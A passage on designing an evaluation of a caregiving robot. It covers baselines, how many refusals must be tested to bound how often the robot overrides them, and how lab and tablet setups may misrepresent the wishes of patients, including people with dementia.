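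People should also watch the videos and guess each participant's choice. If they do no better than the robot, the participants may not have shown what they wanted, and the robot would need to ask. The robot should also be compared with one that decides only by whether the person has a firm grasp on the object. A more elaborate robot that does no better than this one on refusals hasn't learned to recognise them.

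To be 95% confident that the robot overrides fewer than 5% of refusals, researchers would need 59 refusals without a mistake, ideally from 59 different people. For fewer than 1%, they would need 299. They should count only refusals in which the person touched the object, because refusals without contact are easier and would inflate the result.

The tablet could make people more decided than they would be at home, where they may not know whether they want a drink until it arrives. An "undecided" option would help, and the robot's correct response would then be to wait or ask. Volunteers in a laboratory may also find it easier to turn down a robot than patients who depend on one would. Some people with dementia could choose between two picture cards instead of using a tablet, but others would not remember their choice by the time the robot reached them. Carers who know them well would need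 to judge from the video whether they wanted the object.
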